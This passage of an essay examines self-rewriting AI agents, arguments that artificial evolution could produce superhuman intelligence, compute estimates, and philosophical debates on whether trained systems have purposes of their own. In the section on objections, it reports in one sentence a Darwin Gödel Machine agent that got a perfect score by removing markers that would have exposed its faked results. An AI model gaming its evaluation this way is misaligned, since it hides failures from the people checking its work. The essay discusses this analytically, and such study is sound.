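Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence of general improvement. That is reasonable for SWE-bench Verified, but on Polyglot the evolved scaffold solved only about three more of the 225 exercises with each model. The changes to the scaffold probably corrected weaknesses that mainly affected o3-mini, the model used during its evolution.

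Later scaffolds transferred better. Yan and colleagues tested their scaffold with seven other models, and it beat the starting scaffold with every one, by an average of 25.7 percentage points. That test reused the 60 Polyglot exercises on which the scaffold had evolved. With its original model, the scaffold also beat the one from Group-Evolving Agents on exercises not used in selection.

Gains compound if each improvement makes later ones larger or quicker. The transferred hyperagents made faster progress over 50 iterations. But when the researchers ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, starting from transferred hyperagents led to a score of 0.64, compared with 0.61 from the original agent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The early advantage had largely disappeared, which looks more like a head start than compounding. Zhang and colleagues say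 that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The scores in these experiments also level off. By the second generation of its main Polyglot run, population-centred evolution had solved all 60 exercises used for selection, so those exercises could not measure further progress. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agents solved 75 per cent of the 60 selection tasks, and all the agents together solved 85 per cent. Group-Evolving Agents together solved about 84 per cent. The newer method was therefore better at combining the population's abilities in one agent, but hardly extended what the population could do. Faulty tests may explain some of the unsolved tasks, and the fixed language model may explain others.

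Changing the language model raised the score on Polyglot about as much as evolution did. Eighty cycles of evolution with o3-mini raised it from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original, unevolved scaffold raised it from 14.2 to 32.0 per cent.

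## Whether artificial evolution could reach and exceed human intelligence

The agents that rewrite their own code get much of their ability from a language model that people trained. Biological evolution produced human intelligence without starting from such a model. Several writers have concluded that evolution on a computer could also reach human intelligence and then exceed it.

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of this argument in 1962. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he described a baby as the product of billions of years of evolution, of which our ancestors had spent only a million in human form. He therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more, but getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage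 to the cost. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared the situation to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had proved that flight was possible, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes people had far surpassed them. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the reasoning as premises and a conclusion. Applied to artificial evolution, it needs four premises:

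1. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and without extraordinary luck.
2. What a blind process did, a process that people direct on computers can also do.
3. The necessary computing power will be available.
4. Nothing fixes the upper limit of intelligence at the human level.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success shows only that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers succeed by running evolution on fast computers. Only this second version, the one about artificial evolution, needs the third premise.

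### How lucky was evolution?

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities, that most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence and that only one in 10^1000 does. In either case, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because a planet where it didn't has nobody to study it. Because of this observation selection effect, we may not be able to infer from our own existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

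How serious the problem is depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms on heads, but only 1 per cent are on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, which cancels the effect of finding yourself in the first ten rooms and leaves even odds.

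The Self-Indication Assumption practically rules out the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve, since easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. But Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biological evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts the assumption should still risk ten billion dollars to win one cent by betting against the hard case. Because it can override so much evidence, the assumption is a weak foundation for the first premise. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the answer depends on details of evolutionary history that the selection effect does not distort.

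Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, is one such detail. The selection effect guarantees that every step necessary for intelligence happened among our own ancestors, but not that any of those steps also happened in another lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus, after many failed attempts to reach a lobster in a sealed fishbowl, holds the bowl and pulls out the cork. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

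In a set of slides, Shulman gives three ways to read this evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow, an octopus or a chimpanzee and that of a human. Or evolution may have been lucky earlier, in producing a common ancestor whose nervous system was easy to extend. Eyes are a similar case, since they developed in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The absence of a second human-level species proves little, because the first one to appear may prevent others from evolving.

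The timing of evolution also limits how much luck was involved. Suppose intelligence requires *n* steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is then proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets that succeed within their habitable period *T*, the share that have done so by time *t* is

(*t*/*T*)^*n*

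If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and 1.1 billion remain, *t*/*T* is 0.8. With three hard steps, 51 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With seven, the figure is 21 per cent, which the economist Robin Hanson also obtained, and with twenty it is about 1 per cent. Our arrival date therefore fits a few hard steps much better than dozens. It is also some evidence against intelligence evolving very easily, as the physicist Brandon Carter argued, because intelligence would then probably have appeared much earlier in Earth's history.

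Given this evidence, evolution from worms to humans probably didn't depend on a long series of lucky accidents. The origin of life or of nerve cells could still have been extremely lucky, or there could have been one lucky step late in evolution. Early luck matters less for AI, since engineers don't have to reinvent cells and already have artificial neurons, though these might lack something important that real neurons have.

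### Can a directed process do what a blind one did?

Moravec supported the second premise by arguing that evolution and engineering face the same difficulty. The number of ways to arrange a set of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, so both have to build in stages. Settling a few parts at a time makes the search far shorter, as it did for the bit string divided into blocks. Moravec concluded that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly hard.

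People can also avoid much of evolution's waste, because natural selection did not select specifically for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that larger brains use more energy and mature more slowly, that learning is less useful where animals die young, and that arms races with parasites drove much of selection. A programmer can select for problem-solving directly and gradually make the tests harder. The no-free-lunch theorem is not an obstacle, since it limits human designers as much as it limits evolution.

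But existing evolutionary algorithms also leave out things that helped biological evolution. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) emphasises development, the process by which genes build a body. Some genes switch whole groups of other genes on and off, so a small mutation can reuse an existing structure elsewhere. In one experiment, changing these controls made fruit flies grow eye-like structures on their wings. When a limb develops, other tissues form around the bones in response to signals, so a change in the skeleton doesn't need a matching mutation for every muscle. Most genetic algorithms instead tune variables within a structure that people have fixed.

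Sims's virtual creatures had a simple form of development, since one node in the genotype could produce a row of legs. Programmers could go further, but artificial worlds have levelled off for reasons that researchers still dispute, and a programmer can't add a missing ingredient without knowing what it is. The flight analogy is weak for a similar reason, because anyone can see whether an aeroplane stays in the air, but a good score on an intelligence test may mean only that a program exploits a flaw in the test.

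### Two objections to evolution on a computer

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that purely algorithmic systems can achieve neither general intelligence nor truly open-ended evolution. Their argument starts from affordances, the uses that a thing offers to a particular organism. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or serve as the tip of a fishing spear. Nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce the next one from those already known. Organisms discover new uses and build on them, whereas an algorithm, in their view, can explore only the possibilities that its definitions already contain.

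They are probably right that the list can't be written, but a search doesn't need a list of everything it might find. In an exact parallel from computer science, no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a simple program can find every one that does by running them all a few steps at a time and noting which have finished. Programs have also found uses that nobody listed for them. Tierra's parasites used their neighbours' copying code, and one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that would have exposed its fake results.

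Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that Tierra's instructions limited in advance what its programs could do. But the laws of physics limit organisms too, so the disagreement is about whether a computer could simulate an organism and its surroundings closely enough. Chalmers thinks it could, because the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine whose parts follow laws. Roli and his colleagues deny that any formal model fully captures how an organism produces and maintains itself. Even if they are right, they would still have to show that intelligence depends on what the model leaves out.

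The physicist David Deutsch raises a more modest doubt in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He suspects that nobody has yet produced real evolution on a computer. When a program evolves a robot's walk, the programmer has already supplied a suitable body, a convenient set of commands and a way of scoring attempts. Much of the knowledge of how to walk may be in those choices, leaving evolution only to adjust the details. Deutsch outlines a test that would take a robot built for another purpose, fill its program with random numbers, and add mutation and selection. If the robot ever walked better than it did at the start, he would admit he was wrong.

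Some experiments come close to what he asks for. Self-copying programs arose from random bytes, and AutoML-Zero, starting with empty programs, rediscovered how to train neural networks by gradient descent. Neither result fully meets his conditions, because people chose the instructions the programs could use, and whether self-copying programs arose depended heavily on that choice.

But Deutsch's standard is stricter than the second premise requires, because a process that people direct may use as much human knowledge as they can give it. His objection is strongest against the hope that evolution could produce a mind without anyone first understanding how minds work. If most of the knowledge has to come from the designers, they would need much of that understanding before they began.

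### How much computing would it take?

In 1976 Moravec thought a lack of computing power was the main obstacle. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations on million-pixel images every second. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time, took at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He expected engineers could close the gap in about ten years.

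*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply in the files of Stanford's AI laboratory, was apparently written by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times more processing power, but thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Both men were partly right. A single modern graphics card far outperforms a million PDP-10s, and that much power did not produce human-level AI by itself. But the methods that later succeeded needed far more computing than anyone had in 1976.

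Rerunning evolution would take much more. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compared several biological estimates of the computing needed to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world economy profoundly. Her evolution anchor adds up the computation of all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as small as a nematode worm, that 10^21 such animals were alive at a time, and that together they performed 10^25 operations per second. That is 10,000 operations per second for each worm. Over roughly a billion years, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds, the total is

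10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead. They assumed that a computer would simulate 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, and concluded that it would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. But the operations per second they list for each neuron give a lower end of about 10^34. With that correction, the year's total would be about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations, so Cotra's figure is slightly below the range.

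As of September 2025, the largest training run with a published estimate was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The table compares this figure with the medians of Cotra's anchors, assuming that the largest run grows fivefold every year. Three of the anchors assume a neural network comparable to the brain and differ in how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well.

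| Anchor | Operations | Years of fivefold growth from 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| One human's brain activity up to adulthood, after adjustments | 10^28 | 2 |
| Neural network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 6 |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10 |
| Neural network, feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 11 |
| Neural network, feedback after hours to decades | 10^38 | 16 |
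| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 20 |

The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger than the Grok 4 run. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about that size around 2045, but better hardware alone can't sustain that growth. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, which is about 1.4-fold a year, so spending would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to make up the difference. After twenty years, a single run would cost about a hundred billion times as much as today, far more than the world produces in a year. If spending stayed constant and hardware kept improving at the same rate, closing the gap would take about 96 years.

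### Shortcuts and hidden costs

Nobody would have to repeat all that computation, however. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed the evolution anchor in 2023, note that Cotra's estimate is for the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and better ones would lower it. Several shortcuts are available:

- **Skipping irrelevant problems.** A program doesn't have to evolve digestion or resistance to parasites.
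- **Shorter tests.** A few minutes of problem-solving may reveal as much about a candidate as a whole simulated life.
- **Evolving only what is inherited.** The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far less than a list of all the connections in a brain. Evolution could search for a compact starting point and leave the rest to learning.
- **Better mutations.** A language model proposes far fewer useless changes to a program than random mutation does.
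- **A later start.** A search can begin with a trained neural network instead of a worm.

Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether efficiency gains of this kind would reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, they would reach the requirement in about 13 years with a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude, or in about six years with a reduction of 10. With a reduction of 25, they would already be well past it. The anchor is therefore useful as a rough upper limit on the computation one method would need, but we can infer very little from it about when that method might succeed.

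The estimate may be too low even as an upper limit, because it counts only the computation in brains and not the computation needed to simulate the physical world in which they evolved. Cotra expects an environment to need much less computation than the agent in it, which is reasonable for text or simple games. Sempere questions whether this holds for a world in which intelligence could evolve.

Suppose the environment gets as much computing as the brains, which is 10^25 operations per second. That amounts to 2 × 10^10 operations per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, enough for fairly detailed landscapes. But if it is divided among the 10^21 worms, each gets only 10,000 operations per second to simulate its body and everything that touches it. Whether this is enough depends on how much detail intelligence needs in order to evolve, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

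Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They also considered using robots in the real world, which would provide perfect physics without any simulation. But robots can't run faster than real time, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years. The evolution of intelligence may also depend on luck. If it happens on only one planet in a million, a faithful simulation would need about a million planets to be reasonably sure of success.

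### Is there a ceiling at the human level?

The fourth premise has better support than the others. Good considered it "odds on" that machines have no ceiling below human genius. He suggested that human brains had stopped growing because a larger head would make people top-heavy, a taller body would strain the bones, and smaller neurons might not signal reliably. None of these limits applies to a computer. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible intelligence.

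A stronger objection is that progress may slow down soon after the human level. Chalmers's argument for far greater intelligence relies on his "proportionality thesis", that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. Machines would still exceed the human level in the second case, but not by much. These figures assume that a single number can measure intelligence, which is doubtful.

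Evolution in the breeder scenario has a further limit, because it needs a scorer that can tell better candidates from worse ones. A computer can check a mathematical proof that no person would have found, but when the score depends on human judgment, as with a political strategy, selection may start to favour whatever impresses the judges. This limit applies equally to reinforcement learning. It suggests that artificial evolution would exceed human abilities first in areas where there is a reliable test.

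### AI-generating algorithms

The most detailed proposal for building general intelligence this way comes from Jeff Clune, a co-creator of MAP-Elites, POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he contrasts it with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and then have to fit them together. He argues that in machine learning, learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones, as happened with the features used to recognise images, and so he expects the same to happen with the design of AI itself.

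An AI-generating algorithm would start simply and produce general intelligence by itself. Clune describes three "pillars" of this work. The first two are searches for network architectures and for the learning algorithms that train them. The third generates the environments in which the agents learn, so that new challenges keep appearing as the agents improve. The searches may use evolution, gradient descent or both. Clune thinks this path could be faster than building general intelligence by hand, though he is uncertain. He recommends pursuing it partly because it might also explain how evolution produced humans.

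Researchers have made progress on each pillar separately. NEAT evolves architectures, AutoML-Zero searches over learning procedures, a search of that kind also produced the learning rule in DeepMind's 2025 *Nature* paper, and POET and OMNI-EPIC generate tasks. Nobody has yet combined all three pillars into a system that reaches general intelligence from a simple start. The third pillar, generating tasks, is the hardest because existing systems either run out of new challenges in their narrow worlds or rely on a language model to invent them. Using a language model saves a great deal of work, but the model is itself a product of the manual path and is trained on an enormous amount of human writing. If Hughes and colleagues are right that superhuman AI requires open-endedness, the third pillar is also the most important.

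### Comparison with the strongest current systems

The AI systems that surpass people on many tests in late 2026 came mainly from gradient descent and reinforcement learning. No developer has announced a comparable system that evolved from random programs. Engineers have used a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations to reproduce much of what evolution achieved, which supports the first version of the evolutionary argument but not the second. Rerunning evolution may still be possible, but people who want intelligent machines now have a much faster way to build them.

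These systems also challenge the view that algorithms could never do such things. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can answer that a test sets the task in advance, whereas an organism has to find out for itself what is worth doing. That is a fair point about tests, but it leaves a much smaller gap than the "fundamental limits" on general AI in their title suggest. Luck also remains a problem, because language models learned from text that evolved minds had written. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce those minds, the models benefited from it, and their success doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce from scratch.

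Training these models is not evolution in the sense the evolutionary argument uses, because it does not produce copies that compete. Erden and Faltings suggest viewing a network's random initial weights as a pool of variation from which gradient descent selects useful patterns. But they say this selection happens only once, because the network cannot generate fresh variation without disturbing what it has learned.

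Evolutionary methods have made modest contributions to current AI. AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres and the training of its Gemini models slightly more efficient. Evolutionary search produced the Lion training rule and AmoebaNet, a 2018 image-recognition network that outperformed the best hand-designed ones. In 2024, researchers at Sakana AI evolved recipes for merging existing language models, and one merged model solved Japanese mathematics problems better than any of the models it came from. Evolution also improves scaffolds, although switching to a stronger language model can help about as much.

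In most of these cases, evolution searched where an exact gradient was unavailable, such as among programs and network designs, while gradient descent did the learning. The two can reinforce each other. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its changes, so speeding up their training helps produce the models that will propose later changes. But it cut training time by only 1 per cent, which is far too little to start the kind of explosion that Good and Chalmers describe. An explosion would require each round of improvement to make the next at least as productive, and the experiments with self-rewriting agents have not shown this.

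## When an evolved or trained system has purposes of its own

A machine could exceed human abilities and still be only a tool, as a pocket calculator is, so whether an evolved or trained system could have purposes of its own is a separate question. Philosophers approach it through intentionality, the property of being about something. A map is about a town, and the belief that it is raining is about the weather. An intentional agent's own goals and representations explain its behaviour. Betty the crow, for instance, bent her wire because she wanted the food and expected a hook to lift it.

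Agency in this sense differs from consciousness, the capacity to feel. A machine might pursue goals without feeling anything, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Checkers programs that learned led to an early public dispute over whether a trained system can have purposes of its own. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. The checkers programs used tactics that nobody had foreseen, and Wiener concluded that such programs escape the full control of their makers. He compared the problem to slavery, in which an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, although complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience.

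Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the abridged version in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as the machine.

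The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Wiener claimed that machines could be original and too fast to control, but not that they had a will. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, there was no essential difference in Wiener's theory of control between a person moving intentionally and a torpedo following its target, because feedback explains both. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener agreed that computers might get the upper hand, but he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, later quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener had denied machines "an independent will", and judged Wiener's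 later fears largely unjustified.

Samuel was right that he had given his program its aim, because he had fixed the weight it gave to an advantage in pieces. But in his reply he inferred whose aim it was from where it came from. People also get many of their aims from parents and teachers, and we don't conclude that those aims belong to someone else.

### The argument from artefacts

Many philosophers have defended a version of Samuel's view. They distinguish derived intentionality, which a thing has only because a maker or user lends it, from original intentionality, which it has without borrowing. The word "milk" on a shopping list means milk because people use it that way, whereas the shopper's thought of milk doesn't seem to need anyone else's interpretation. The argument then runs:

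1. An artefact's states mean only what its makers and users intend, and it serves only their purposes.
2. Every computer program is an artefact.
3. Therefore no program has meanings or purposes of its own.

The example of an encyclopedia makes the first premise plausible. If someone puts its text into a computer that answers questions, the encyclopedia becomes more convenient, but it still means something only to the people who consult it. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment (1980) also supports the premise. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

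But "artefact" has two senses in this argument. If it means something people made for a purpose, the second premise is doubtful, because nobody wrote or intended the self-copying programs that arose from random bytes. If it means anything that runs on a machine people built, those programs are artefacts, but the encyclopedia gives no reason to think the first premise is true of them.

Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He describes three ways to predict what a system will do. We can apply the laws of nature to its parts (the physical stance), assume that it will work as designed (the design stance), or treat it as having beliefs and goals and assume that it will act sensibly on them (the intentional stance). The intentional stance lets us predict that a good chess program will take an undefended queen, even if we know nothing about its code. For Dennett,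 a system that we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and goals in the only sense there is. A thermostat barely qualifies, if at all, because we can already learn everything we want to know about it from the design stance.

### A coin detector in Panama

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett defends this view with two cases. The first is a drinks machine with a device that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q. Some worthless metal discs do too, and we call that a mistake. But only the purposes of the people who build and use the device make it a quarter detector that sometimes errs, rather than a faultless detector of quarters and certain discs.

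Someone then ships the device to Panama, whose quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 were struck from the same metal stock as American quarters. Standard drinks machines can't tell the two coins apart. If the local drinks company chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, the mistakes change:

| Coin that puts the device into state Q | In the United States | In its new job in Panama |
|---|---|---|
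| American quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Worthless disc | Mistake | Mistake |

Nothing inside the device has changed. If it arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would not yet mean anything new, because nobody would have selected it to accept those coins.

Most philosophers accept this account of the coin detector but refuse to apply it to people. Suppose that Jones, without knowing it, is taken to a planet where animals called schmorses look exactly like horses. Dennett's critics say that when Jones sees one, there must be a fact about whether he mistakenly believes he sees a horse or correctly believes he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks that, as with the coin detector, there is no such fact if Jones's history and surroundings support both interpretations equally well.

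### The robot and the sleeper

In the second case, a person wants to live until the year 2401 and must hibernate until then. A fixed shelter couldn't move out of the way if someone decided to build a road through it, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and judge whether to cooperate with other robots that need the same supplies. The sleeper can't advise it, so it must form its own plans, some of which may take a century. It may act against the sleeper's interests, for instance if another robot persuades it to give up its mission.

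The argument from artefacts implies that all the robot's purposes still belong to the sleeper. Dennett replies that we are in the robot's position. Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve genes, and genes, like the sleeper, cannot act for themselves. If the robot's intentionality is merely derived, ours must be too, and Dennett accepts this conclusion. If anything has original intentionality, he says, it is natural selection, a process that represents nothing and has no foresight. In Samuel's terms, he chooses the second option but denies that it makes the human will an illusion.

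The comparison is strongest if we separate two meanings of "derived", because a purpose can come from elsewhere and still be one's own. The coin detector's purpose depends on its users and changes when they give the device a new job. The robot's purpose is derived only in the sense that it came from the sleeper, and the robot would go on protecting the capsule even if the sleeper had died in the first year. Our purposes resemble the robot's. People use contraception even though it limits the spread of their genes, and their genes can't prevent it.

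### Replies to Dennett

Searle replies that natural selection only behaves as if it had purposes. Since it has no real ones, our intentionality can't come from it and must come from the causal powers of our brains. He also ties intentionality to consciousness, holding that a mental state must at least be capable of becoming conscious. On this view, a system that felt nothing would have no real goals, however well it planned. Whether a machine is an agent then depends on the harder question of whether it is conscious. Searle also does not say which powers of the brain produce intentionality, so we can't check whether a machine lacks them.

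Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that the coin detector has only derived intentionality and thought it irrelevant to the human mind. His own theory explains the meaning of a thought by its causes. A cow in the dark may make me think "horse", but only because horses cause that thought. Horses would still cause it if cows never did, so the thought means horse. Dennett objects that this cannot show that the thought means horse rather than "horse or anything that looks just like one". Even if Fodor's theory works, it doesn't require a brain, and a robot with cameras could have states that depend on horses in the same way.

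In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa find four claims in Dennett's writing: that humans lack original intentionality, that humans have only derived intentionality, that the two kinds are not distinct, and that original intentionality does not exist at all. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. The second and third claims are hard to combine, because calling our intentionality derived assumes the distinction. They point out that even if thoughts got their meaning from language, language would then have original meaning. They add that any innate knowledge we have does not consist of representations that our genes use.

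This last point is a good reply, since a source without meanings can't pass any on. But if natural selection produced meaning where there was none, the first premise of the argument from artefacts loses much of its support. Selection in a computer might produce meaning in the same way, even though people built the computer.

### Does natural selection design anything?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, accuses Dennett of misunderstanding natural selection. His first objection comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has a son and a daughter, and a mutation gives the daughter a useful trait. The son dies young, and the daughter passes the trait to her own daughter. The granddaughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death made no difference to whether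 she has it. If so, selection cannot explain why an individual has a trait, although it can still explain why the trait is common.

Karen Neander answers that selection helps to explain traits when it acts repeatedly, and the Avida experiment supports her. Programs in Avida evolved the hardest function, EQU, only when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions, so earlier selection partly explains why a program could perform EQU. Nanay leaves this dispute open, and notes that Dennett needs to explain intentionality only in the human population, not in each individual.

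His second objection is that the comparison with a designer is circular. My heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts were selected for pumping blood, but this explanation works only if mine is also a heart. Nanay considers three ways to decide what counts as one:

- By function, a heart is whatever is supposed to pump blood. This assumes the function that selection was meant to explain.
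- By shape, a fish's heart and a badly malformed human heart would fail to qualify.
- By descent, an eagle's wing would be the same kind of thing as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. We could count only recent ancestors, but to decide how recent, we would have to ask when selection began to favour flight, which brings function back in.

He concludes that a programmer's design determines a program's purpose in a way that natural selection does not determine a mind's. He adds that this doesn't show that computers cannot think.

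The circle seems avoidable, however. We can say that a structure was copied from earlier ones, and that those left more copies because they pumped blood, without first deciding which structures to call hearts. We have to infer this history for animals, but an evolutionary algorithm can record every copy, change and score, so the objection is weaker for evolved programs.

### Purpose from a history of selection

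Ruth Millikan based a general theory of function on this kind of history in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In her account, a thing's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that caused them to be copied. A sperm's proper function is to fertilise an egg, although most never do. A thing's function can therefore differ from what it usually does, and a thing can fail to perform its function.

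Representation needs two further parts, one that produces a sign and one that uses it. The sign represents whatever had to be true for the second part to do its job in the past. When a small dark object moves past a frog, its eye sends a signal and its tongue shoots out. A frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Millikan holds that the signal means something like "food here", because the tongue's response helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought in food, so a signal triggered by a pellet is an error. If the signal meant only "small dark moving object", the frog would have made no mistake.

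An evolved program can clearly have proper functions in this sense. The copying loop of a Tierra program exists because earlier loops like it made copies. The case of a trained program is less clear. Reinforcement learning resembles selection, but gradient descent does not choose among copies, so a strict reading of Millikan's account might exclude it. A looser reading would include any process that keeps a part because of its effects, and gradient descent strengthens the parts of a network that reduce its error.

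### Purpose from learning

Fred Dretske thought that past selection was not enough to give a system purposes of its own. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he wanted to show how the meaning of an internal state could help cause behaviour. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a tone is sounding. At first, a brain state merely indicates the tone, as smoke indicates fire. Through the reward, the rat learns to press the lever when it is in that state. The state now causes the movement because of what it indicates, and from then on it has the function of indicating the tone. It can also be wrong, for instance if a similar noise triggers it.

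Dretske concluded that an inherited reflex gives an animal no reasons of its own, because the reflex exists due to what an internal state indicated to the animal's ancestors, not because of anything in the animal's own life. He told Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. The sleeper's robot might therefore begin with borrowed purposes and gain its own through learning. For Dretske, training is the better route to purposes of its own, while a strict reader of Millikan would choose evolution.

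Fodor asked when learning is supposed to end and the meaning become fixed. If the rat is still learning, a response to the wrong noise could be part of its training rather than a mistake, and any dividing line seems arbitrary. Dennett adds that if learning can give a state its meaning within one life, selection should be able to do so over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and there is a good reason for this even though the chick doesn't know it. Dretske's distinction is still useful, because a rat can learn a new response when the tone's meaning changes, while the chick can only do what its ancestors did.

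### Swampman and two kinds of program

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by pure coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it cannot recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing. Applying four of the accounts to Swampman, to an Avida organism and to a language model gives very different answers, some of which go beyond what their authors wrote:

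| Does it have purposes of its own? | Swampman | Avida organism | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes | Barely | Yes, where goals predict what it does |
| Millikan | No | It has functions, but probably no goals | Yes, if training counts as selection |
| Dretske | Not until it learns | No | Yes, where training gave its internal states their role |
| Searle | Yes | No | No |

Many people find it absurd to say that Swampman has no goals when it reaches for the door handle. Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, ridicules the similar claim that a duplicate of a person would not be conscious, calling it "origin chauvinism". His argument also applies to agency, since anyone who treats Swampman as having Davidson's plans will predict its movements correctly. Millikan can answer that she is explaining what things are for, and that our intuitions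 about impossible coincidences are a poor guide to that.

The first program in Avida to perform EQU did so through a fresh mutation, which makes it a small, real counterpart to the Swampman thought experiment. By Millikan's account, its new code had no function yet, but identical code in a later descendant did, because by then the code had helped the lineage multiply. The two programs would behave identically. A piece of code's history therefore explains why it is there, but predicting what a system will do next requires examining how it works now.

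Like the cuckoo chick, an Avida organism has functions that are not its goals. Its instructions are there because they helped earlier programs reproduce, but it doesn't represent reproduction as an aim or look for another way to copy itself if the usual one fails.

### Does agency need a living body?

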